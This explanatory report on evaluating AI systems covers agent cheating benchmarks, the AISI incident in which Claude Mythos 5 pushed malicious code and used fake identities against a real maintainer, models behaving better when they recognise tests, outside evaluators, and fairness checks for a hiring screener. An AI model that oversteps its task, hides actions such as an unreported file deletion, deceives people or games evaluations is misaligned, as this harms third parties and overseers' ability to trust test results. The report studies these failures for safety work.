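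The calculation assumes that the runs are independent and resemble real use. If a tester runs 30 scenarios 100 times each, and the agent behaves almost identically in every run of the same scenario, the 3,000 runs contain little more information than 30 runs would. The bound would then be close to 10%. Writing more scenarios is therefore usually better than repeating the same ones, although it takes more work.

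### Gray Swan's cheating rates

In its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched in December 2026, the security company Gray Swan publishes the results of 17 safety benchmarks. One measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. For each of 25 scenarios, Gray Swan calculates the share of runs in which the agent cheated, then averages those shares. It has tested 20 models this way.

| Model | Cheating rate |
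|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 1.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 8.0% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | 18.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 62.8% |

The last figure comes from *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), which reports that the scenarios cover 11 environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one example, an agent had to free up space in storage that several teams shared. It deleted a large file that another team was still using and finished without reporting the deletion.

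The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is far too wide to blame on chance or a few disputed grades. Small differences near the top mean much less, because an average does not show where the failures occurred. A model would score 0.8% if it cheated in a fifth of its runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. It would score 8% if it always cheated in two scenarios and never elsewhere. A business whose work resembled one of those two scenarios would face a much higher risk of cheating than the 8% average.

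These rates are therefore not forecasts for ordinary use. Gray Swan chose scenarios in which an agent could cheat, but many everyday tasks offer no such opportunity, and others may offer opportunities that none of the 25 scenarios includes. Gray Swan also keeps its test items private so that developers can't train on them, which makes it harder for outsiders to judge how realistic the scenarios are.

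Cawley (2026), in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, quotes the argument that minor cheating is a warning about more serious settings. That seems a reasonable basis for investigating a model with a high score. But a model that behaves well on short, easy tasks may still behave badly on a long task that it can't complete honestly.

*Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from the website Reward Hacking in the Wild, collects 3,607 public reports of misbehaving AI agents, which a language model sorted into overlapping categories. About 43% involve overeagerness, and only 6% involve reward hacking, which means passing a task's checks while defeating its purpose. The website classes 3.4% of the reports as severe. Nobody has verified the reports, and there is no count of the tasks that went well, so they can't be used to calculate a failure rate.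 They do suggest that a company that tests only for reward hacking will miss much of what bothers users.

### What went wrong in the UK test

In July 2026, AI agents engaged in real misconduct during an AISI test of their abilities. AISI had asked the agents to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute ran the challenge 122 times across seven models, and in ten runs an agent acted against real people or organisations on the live internet. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

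In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who refused the code. AISI has found no evidence of real-world harm.

The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off safeguards that normally block dangerous cyber activity. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that it could not solve the challenge within the intended scope. But AISI notes that agents also misbehaved in some runs with correct instructions. The agents had not been told whether they could deceive anyone.

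AISI had no real-time monitoring of the agents' actions, and the alarm came from general security monitoring. In Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*, Ciaran Martin, the founding head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, identifies the lack of monitoring as the common failure in this and similar incidents at other organisations. This criticism is fair, and AISI has promised real-time monitoring and tighter limits on internet access.

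Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) confirms that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organisations in nine of its 43 runs. Anthropic called the model's conduct "a severe form of dishonesty", according to Bot Mutiny's *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test* (2026).

### What the replay changed

During the incident, Mythos 5 described the people it targeted as simulated. To find out whether better information would have stopped it, AISI's researchers replayed the incident without internet access, using another model to simulate the results of each action (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*).

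Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code and added up to 16 clarifications, such as that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. In separate runs with each version, they either let the model continue the task or asked it directly whether an attack would harm a real person.

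After about four of the clarifications, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would cause harm and was outside the scope of the task. But when it continued the task instead of answering, it attacked in every run, even with all 16 clarifications. The researchers then added a section telling it not to attack, and it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

Other models had a similar gap between answers and conduct, although its size depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear in three models. These results are a strong argument against testing conduct with a questionnaire. An employer could ask its scheduling agent whether it would use a manager's password, get the right answer, and still learn little about what the agent would do when it had interviews left to book.

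Mythos 5 also gave poor reasons for believing that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it inferred that a test designer had planted the project's instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many real programmers use such assistants. All the clearly invalid reasons the researchers found supported the conclusion that let the model carry on. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded models for completing tasks even when their reasoning was faulty. They acknowledge that their evidence for this is indirect because they lack information about the training.

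### What newer models did

To see whether the incident was isolated, Järviniemi and colleagues ran eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. They measured how often each model tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the challenge.

| Model | Runs | Runs with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% |
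| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 500 | 1% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% |

Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better, while OpenAI's newer models did worse than GPT-5.5. In September, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) had reported the worsening at OpenAI, based on tests that AISI ran before GPT-6 Astra's public release.

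The zero for Opus 5.5 is more reassuring than the zero for GPT-5.5. When Opus 5.5 held back from attacking, its reasoning mostly mentioned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. GPT-5.5's reasoning mostly mentioned practical obstacles, so it might attack more often where attacking is easier. With only 300 runs, Opus 5.5's true rate could still be as high as about 1%, or 3% if the three runs of each challenge always turned out alike. The figure for Opus 4.8 may be too low, because 153 of its 200 runs ended early when it ran out of room for text.

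### When a model recognises the test

Newer Claude models were also much more likely than Mythos 5 to mention in their reasoning that AISI might be testing their conduct. Mythos 5 did so in only 2% of runs. If a model behaves well because it recognises a test, its score will overstate how well it behaves in real use.

Suppose a model recognises 80% of test runs as tests and behaves perfectly in all of them, but misbehaves in 5% of the rest, which it takes to be real use. The measured failure rate will be 1%, but the rate in ordinary use could be 5%.

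A tester could discard every run in which the model mentions a test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. The remaining sample may also be too small. If the model mentions a test in 240 of 300 failure-free runs, the other 60 are compatible with a true failure rate of about 5%.

Järviniemi and colleagues therefore do not attribute the newer models' improvement to better alignment. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether the improvement comes from better training or awareness of the test. Both could have contributed, and AISI's experiment can't separate their effects.

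Believing that a situation is simulated can also make a model behave worse, since it might attack an imaginary person because it thinks nobody will get hurt. In 89% of runs, GPT-6 Astra's reasoning stated that its tool results were fabricated, so its 32% figure may exaggerate what it would do on the real internet. Still, the simulated attacks exceeded the limits of its task. A model can also be wrong about what is simulated, as Mythos 5 was about the maintainer, which is another reason not to dismiss such results. Järviniemi and colleagues recommend treating misconduct as important evidence even when the model believes it is in a simulation.

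More realistic tests would help. One approach is OpenAI's method of replaying messages from real conversations, but this is harder to do for agents because their tools' responses must also be convincing. Comparing test results with data from monitoring real use would provide another check. AISI is equally cautious about favourable results. In an earlier study, it found that Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 did not spontaneously sabotage safety research, but it could not rule out that they had recognised the test.

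### Who gets to test

AISI's investigation depended on access that ordinary customers don't have. Its researchers could switch off safeguards, read the models' full reasoning and compare unredacted transcripts with Anthropic. They are also sharing the transcripts with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, for a separate review. Anthropic had already signed an agreement giving METR wide access to investigate four earlier incidents in Anthropic's own cybersecurity tests.

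Both Anthropic and OpenAI have since let outside evaluators work inside the company for longer periods. In *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), Anthropic announced that six METR staff would have access similar to that of its employees. The company can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

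OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each organisation works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for a delay.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners who work inside large banks. The comparison is more accurate about their access than their authority. Bank examiners work for a regulator, and the bank can't refuse to let them in. METR needs the agreement of the company it examines, so it may have reason to avoid a serious dispute. A researcher who tests a public product without an agreement is freer to criticise it, but usually has only black-box access.

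For questions about conduct, the extra access is probably worth some loss of independence. AISI could have established from Mythos 5's actions alone that the model attacked, but not that it had considered the harm and explained it away. The evaluator's right to publish matters more than complete freedom from the company. Narrow redactions do little damage if the report marks them, but delays can do more because the company may have replaced the model by the time the report appears.

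Outside auditing is about to spread to more companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December, according to the Reuters article *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). The deadline implements the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments from September.

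Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the first auditors may have to start without them. The companies will also choose and pay the auditors. In New York, some employers paid for bias audits and then decided not to post the results. An AI company could do the same unless its auditor has a contractual right to publish.

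## Where the three areas affect one another

Fairness, transparency and model behaviour need different evidence, skills and remedies, which is a good reason to give them to different staff. Reporting their results separately also prevents a success in one area from hiding a failure in another. A tool that scores 95 out of 100 for model behaviour, 90 for transparency and 40 for fairness has the same average as a tool that scores 75 in all three, but only the first has a serious problem. Averages can also hide failures within a single area. In *Not Safe for All*, Kim, Choi and Kim (2026) trained a filter to detect harmful image requests using only standard American English. Its accuracy was 95% on average but 68% for the group it served worst.

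In *Operational AI Deployment Assurance*, Alsayed (2026) argues that a system can pass isolated tests and still be unready for use, and that monitoring often ends with a report. Alsayed, who works at an AI assurance company, proposes a Deployment Assurance Score, readiness categories and escalation rules. The argument is sound, but an overall score is safe only if a failure in any one area can block a release.

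The case against separation is that all the teams test the same product. Each can pass it while the product as a whole fails.

### One update, three teams

Suppose 1,000 men and 800 women apply for one job each quarter, and the employer uses a vendor's tool to screen their résumés. At the start of a quarter, the vendor replaces the tool's model without telling the employer. The new model gives lower scores to applicants with career breaks, which are more common among the women. The tool's accuracy is how often its decisions match the judgment of experienced recruiters who read the whole application.

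| | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Men advancing | 200 (20%) | 216 (21.6%) |
| Women advancing | 136 (17%) | 120 (15%) |
| Women's impact ratio | 0.85 | 0.69 |
| Accuracy for men | 90% | 92% |
| Accuracy for women | 90% | 87.5% |
| Overall accuracy | 90% | 90% |

The engineer scores the same fifty résumés every week. Only three of them contain a career break, and two of those fall below the cut-off. The alarm goes off only if at least five résumés fall below it, so the tool passes. Measuring overall accuracy wouldn't help, because the gains for men offset the losses for women.

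HR is supposed to recalculate the impact ratio after any change, but nobody has told HR that there was one, so it doesn't discover the fall in the ratio until the end of the quarter. A check after a week would have been inconclusive anyway, with only about 80 men and 65 women to compare.

The compliance officer checks thirty rejection letters against the logged reasons each month. The new model often gives "limited customer experience" as the reason when a career break lowered an applicant's score. The log stores that reason and the letter repeats it, so the letter passes the check.

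| Failure | Who notices | When |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer women advance | Head of HR | End of the quarter |
| The published audit describes the old model | The next yearly auditor | Up to a year later |
| Letters give a reason that no longer drives the decision | Nobody | Never, under this plan |

By the end of the quarter, 680 women have received rejection letters. If women had advanced at the men's rate, about 53 more would have reached an interview.

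Merging the teams would solve only part of the problem. A single team would probably have heard about the update sooner, but if it ran the same tests, it would still have missed the false reasons. To catch those, someone has to add the missing experience to a few rejected résumés and check whether the scores rise.

### Explanations that conceal an unfair rule

Nobody intended the letters in this example to mislead, but a company could produce misleading explanations deliberately. In *Fairwashing*, Aïvodji, Arai and colleagues (2019) trained a model on US census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. Among the people whose predictions they then set out to explain, the share predicted to be high earners differed by 13 percentage points between men and women.

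The researchers used software to find short lists of if-then rules that imitated the model but looked fairer. It searched for lists with a low value of:

(1 − β) × errors + β × unfairness + λ × number of rules

An error is a case where the list disagrees with the model, and unfairness is the gap between men and women. A higher β puts more weight on making the list look fair, and a higher λ favours shorter lists. The selected list agreed with 90.8% of the model's decisions but had a gap of only 5.8 points. Sex was the second most important factor in the model and the least important in the list.

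Explaining one decision at a time was even easier. For each of 2,634 women the model had rejected, the software found a list that gave the same decision and had no gap among similar people.

Aïvodji, Gambs and colleagues (2021), in *Characterizing the risk of fairwashing*, found that such explanations can also justify later decisions about other people and can transfer between models. They conclude that fairwashing will be difficult to detect in practice. These findings are a strong reason not to judge fairness from explanations. An auditor with records of the decisions could ignore the list and calculate the 13-point gap directly.

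An honest company can hide the same evidence by accident. *Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) describes a tool that lets its user choose which features a counterfactual explanation may mention. If the company excludes sex, no explanation will reveal sex discrimination. The company has good reason to exclude sex from letters to applicants, who need advice they can act on, such as gaining another year's experience. It could still include sex in the explanations that its fairness team sees.

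Asking a model for reasons can also change its decisions. In the hiring tests by Karvonen and Marks, adding a company description led versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o to favour Black candidates by 6 to 9 percentage points when they answered only yes or no. When the models had to reason first, the gap disappeared, but it returned when the prompt also limited acceptances to the top 10% of candidates. An employer that adds written reasons to satisfy a transparency law has therefore changed its screener and needs to test it for fairness again.

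### Side effects of fairness corrections

Karvonen and Marks also tried to remove bias from inside four openly available models. A model represents text internally as long lists of numbers. The researchers compared these numbers for texts about Black and white people, and for texts about men and women, to find the direction in which each pair differed. They then moved every representation to the midpoint:

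corrected = original − (position along the direction − midpoint) × direction

The correction usually reduced the gaps in interview rates to below 1 percentage point, and always to below 2.5. Scores on a broad test of knowledge fell by 0.1 points for Mistral Small and by 3.7 for the smaller of two Gemma 3 models. The correction also moved overall acceptance rates by up to 1.8 points in settings where there had been little bias to correct, which is about 32 people among 1,800 applicants. The trade-off looks very good for Mistral, but an engineer would still need to know about the change.

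Correcting one bias can worsen another. Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, applied four correction methods to ten small models. They used 2,123 test items, each offering a stereotyped sentence, one that contradicts the stereotype and an irrelevant one. If C is the percentage of items where the model prefers a relevant sentence to the irrelevant one, and S the percentage where it prefers the stereotype to its opposite, the combined score is:

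C × min(S, 100 − S) ÷ 50

A model with a C of 90 and an S of 60 scores 72. If a correction lowers S to 55 but also lowers C to 80, the score is still 72, because the loss of coherence offsets the reduction in bias. Chand and colleagues found that corrections aimed at one kind of bias, such as race, frequently increased other biases or reduced coherence. Their results for religion are less certain because only 78 items concerned it, and preferring one sentence to another is quite different from making a hiring decision. Still, an employer that corrects for sex should recheck race and age.

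Some corrections have few drawbacks. When Kim and colleagues retrained their filter on equal amounts of six varieties of English, without using more data overall, its accuracy for the worst-served group rose to 99.95% and its average accuracy also improved. They acknowledge that such balanced data would be hard to collect for many dialects.

### Safety measures that treat people differently

Kim and colleagues also tested existing filters. They used a language model to translate 4,616 image requests into five dialects of English, making 23,080 paired versions. One filter wrongly flagged 15.6% of harmless requests in standard American English, 32.4% in African American English and 43.8% in Chicano English, a variety common among Mexican Americans. Its false alarms fell for Jamaican English. Random typing errors that altered the text's internal representation by a similar amount had almost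 no effect on this filter's false alarms, so unfamiliar spelling alone doesn't explain the differences.

OpenAI's moderation service had the opposite problem. It detected 30.0% of the harmful requests in standard American English, but 4.6 percentage points fewer in Jamaican English and 3.1 points fewer in African American English. Who is affected therefore depends on the filter. Some speakers can't get harmless images, while others are less protected from harmful ones. Native speakers didn't check the translations, so the exact rates may differ for text that people write themselves.

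*Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) argues that false alarms and missed harm have the same cause, because filters react to a text's wording rather than to what it does. Making a filter less sensitive to a dialect would reduce false alarms but would also let through more harm aimed at its speakers. A fairness team that lowers the sensitivity and a safety team that raises it could each improve its own figure while worsening the other's.

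Conversational models can also treat users differently according to their stated race or their dialect. Haq and Saldías (2026) collected more than 24,000 responses from two models for *Dialect vs Demographics*. Google's Gemma 3 failed to complete a writing task 7.5 percentage points more often when the user claimed to be Black than when the user claimed to be white. The gap almost vanished when the only signal of race was an instruction written in African American English, but the answers were slightly more negative in tone.

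Haq and Saldías attribute the pattern to safety training that reacts to explicit words about identity, but their evidence for this cause is weaker than their evidence for the gap. Only 38 of the 1,743 failures were outright refusals. The rest were evasions, such as asking for the full prompt. The other model, from Alibaba, had no refusals.

Alignment training, which teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers, can make bias harder to find. *Aligned but Blind* (2025) compared Llama 3 70B before and after this training. A measure of explicit racial bias fell from 49.6% to 8.1%, but the model became more likely to link the word "black" with negative words. The researchers suggest that the trained model interpreted "black" as a colour rather than a possible reference to race. When the test used names that signalled race, the training reduced this bias instead.

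*Explicit vs. Implicit* (2025) studied two smaller Llama models and found that further training reduced explicit bias while implicit bias stayed about the same. The studies reached different conclusions about whether alignment makes implicit bias worse, but in both, testing with only direct questions would have overstated the improvement.

### Can disclosure replace a duty of fairness?

Colorado dropped its duty to prevent discrimination but kept duties to notify people and explain decisions, so whether disclosure makes systems fairer is a practical question. Disclosure could help applicants correct mistakes and let lawyers compare letters from many people. Employers might also drop a requirement they would be embarrassed to state.

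In the résumé example, even a truthful letter would tell a woman only that her career break counted against her, not that women's selection rate had fallen. Publishing selection rates would reveal the gap between men and women, but New York's audit law lets an employer keep using the tool after publishing results that show such a gap.

Openness about a bias doesn't remove it. Arcuschin and colleagues found that Grok 4.1 Fast discussed applicants' demographics far more often than other models did. One race-related factor appeared in 67.5% of its answers, compared with 6% of GPT-4.1's. In university admissions, Grok sometimes counted an applicant's background as an advantage. A reader could see the bias and object to it, but the model still treated applicants differently.

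To show that disclosure can replace a duty of fairness, researchers would need to measure outcomes, for example by comparing selection rates before and after a disclosure law with those in a similar state without one. If women's average impact ratio rose from 0.78 to 0.86 under the law and from 0.78 to 0.84 elsewhere, the law would account for a rise of about 0.02. Researchers would also need data from a third state that requires employers to prevent discrimination. Disclosure would be an adequate substitute only if it narrowed the gap by about as much as that duty did, and did so by raising women's selection rate rather than lowering men's.

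Experiments on notices have mostly measured whether people understand them, trust the system or still apply, which doesn't answer this question. For now, disclosure is easier to justify as a way to help enforce a duty of fairness than as a replacement for one.

### Monitoring the areas as constraints

Vadlamani and colleagues propose a single method for monitoring different properties. An organisation states each property as a constraint, estimates the risk that the system is violating it, and intervenes when that risk passes an agreed limit. The result then guides the next version of the model.

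The employer could require the women's true impact ratio to be at least 0.8 and intervene if the risk of a violation exceeds 50%. The table assumes that the employer starts with no view about the ratio and that applications arrive evenly over the quarter.

| Evidence | Measured ratio | Risk that the true ratio is below 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Old model, full quarter | 0.85 | 27% |
| New model, first month | 0.69 | 79% |
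| New model, full quarter | 0.69 | 91% |

The employer would have kept the old model and stopped the new one after a month. It would also have to correct for repeated checks, or false alarms would accumulate.

Safety is harder to state as a constraint. Vadlamani and colleagues say that much research still assumes "we know unsafe behavior when we see it".

They name fairness, safety and regulatory compliance as constraints, but discuss transparency mainly as something that increases users' trust. Parts of it would fit their method:

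| Requirement | Possible constraint | Does it fit? |
|---|---|---|
| The notice arrives | No more than 1% of applicants miss it | Yes, as an alarm |
| The stated reason is true | Improving the named factor raises the score in at least 90% of reruns | Yes |
| People understand the reason | At least 80% answer a question about it correctly | Partly, because it requires repeated surveys |
| The published audit covers the current model | The version numbers match | No, because there is no risk to estimate |

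The larger difficulty is that the law may require the employer to notify every applicant. If 1% of 1,800 applicants receive no notice, the employer meets the statistical limit, but 18 people have not received the notice they were owed. The employer can use the limit to decide when to investigate, but not to determine whether it has complied with the law.

### Linking separate teams

The simplest way to link the three areas is a shared version record, which numbers each combination of model, prompt, settings, cut-off, job requirements and letter template. Every audit, notice and test result includes the number of the version it describes. The number changes when any part changes, so everyone can see which results are out of date. In the example, the compliance officer would have found the outdated public audit by comparing two numbers.

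The record depends on the vendor reporting its changes, and testing can't fully replace those reports. In *Fairness Auditing After Model Updating*, Ceross and Zhu (2026) point out that two models can agree on every case in an audit and still differ on other cases, so only the model records can establish that they are identical.

A new version should also trigger a joint retest before it goes live. The vendor runs the old and new versions on the same recent applications, and each team examines the same results. HR compares selection rates, the engineer compares accuracy separately for men and women, and the compliance officer reruns a sample of cases after changing the factor named in the letter.

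Testing both models on the same applications makes small changes easier to detect. Suppose 26 of the 800 women advance only under the old model and 10 only under the new one, for a net loss of 16. McNemar's test gives (26 − 10 − 1)² ÷ 36 = 6.25, which is above the usual threshold of 3.84. Comparing the 17% of women who advanced in one quarter with the 15% who advanced in the next would not have produced a significant result. The joint retest would also have found the problem before the new model went into use.

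Ceross and Zhu studied a similar comparison, using simulated records with known correct answers. They measured:

change in the gap = size of the gap under the new model − size of the gap under the old model

A negative result is not always an improvement, because it can occur when the better-off group does worse, so the teams also need both groups' rates. The conclusions also depend on the statistical method. In 2,000 simulated audits, one way of calculating the uncertainty gave 78 correct conclusions and 3 wrong ones, and left the rest undecided. Another method, applied to the same data, gave 376 correct and 43 wrong. A vendor eager to report progress might prefer the second method, although about one in ten of its firm conclusions was wrong. The teams should therefore choose the method, and the smallest change that matters, before seeing the results.

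Full audits are too slow to repeat for every update. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, note that these audits can take several months and need engineering, legal and compliance staff. They propose that an auditor examine a set of planned models and identify those that would keep the audited fairness measure the same. The vendor could then switch among these models without repeating the whole audit. This would suit a lender that builds its own models better than a vendor that depends on another company's LLM. The method preserves only the audited measure, so an approved update could still make the rejection letters false.

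A shared incident log would help with problems that scheduled tests miss. In the third week after the update, two applicants might complain that their letters ignored years of customer experience. The engineer might notice that both test résumés that fell below the cut-off contain career breaks, and a recruiter might overrule several rejections of women returning to work. Each report would look minor to the team that received it. In the shared log, all of them would be listed under the same new version number, so somebody could connect them weeks before HR's quarterly check.

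The log should contain group totals rather than individuals' demographic data, so that more people can safely read it. It also needs an owner. Gaube and colleagues suggest that a compliance officer could monitor communication between a tool's operators and its developers, and this officer would be well placed to own the log. The owner must be able to suspend automatic rejections while the teams investigate. No team should close an incident until the others have checked whether it affects their area.
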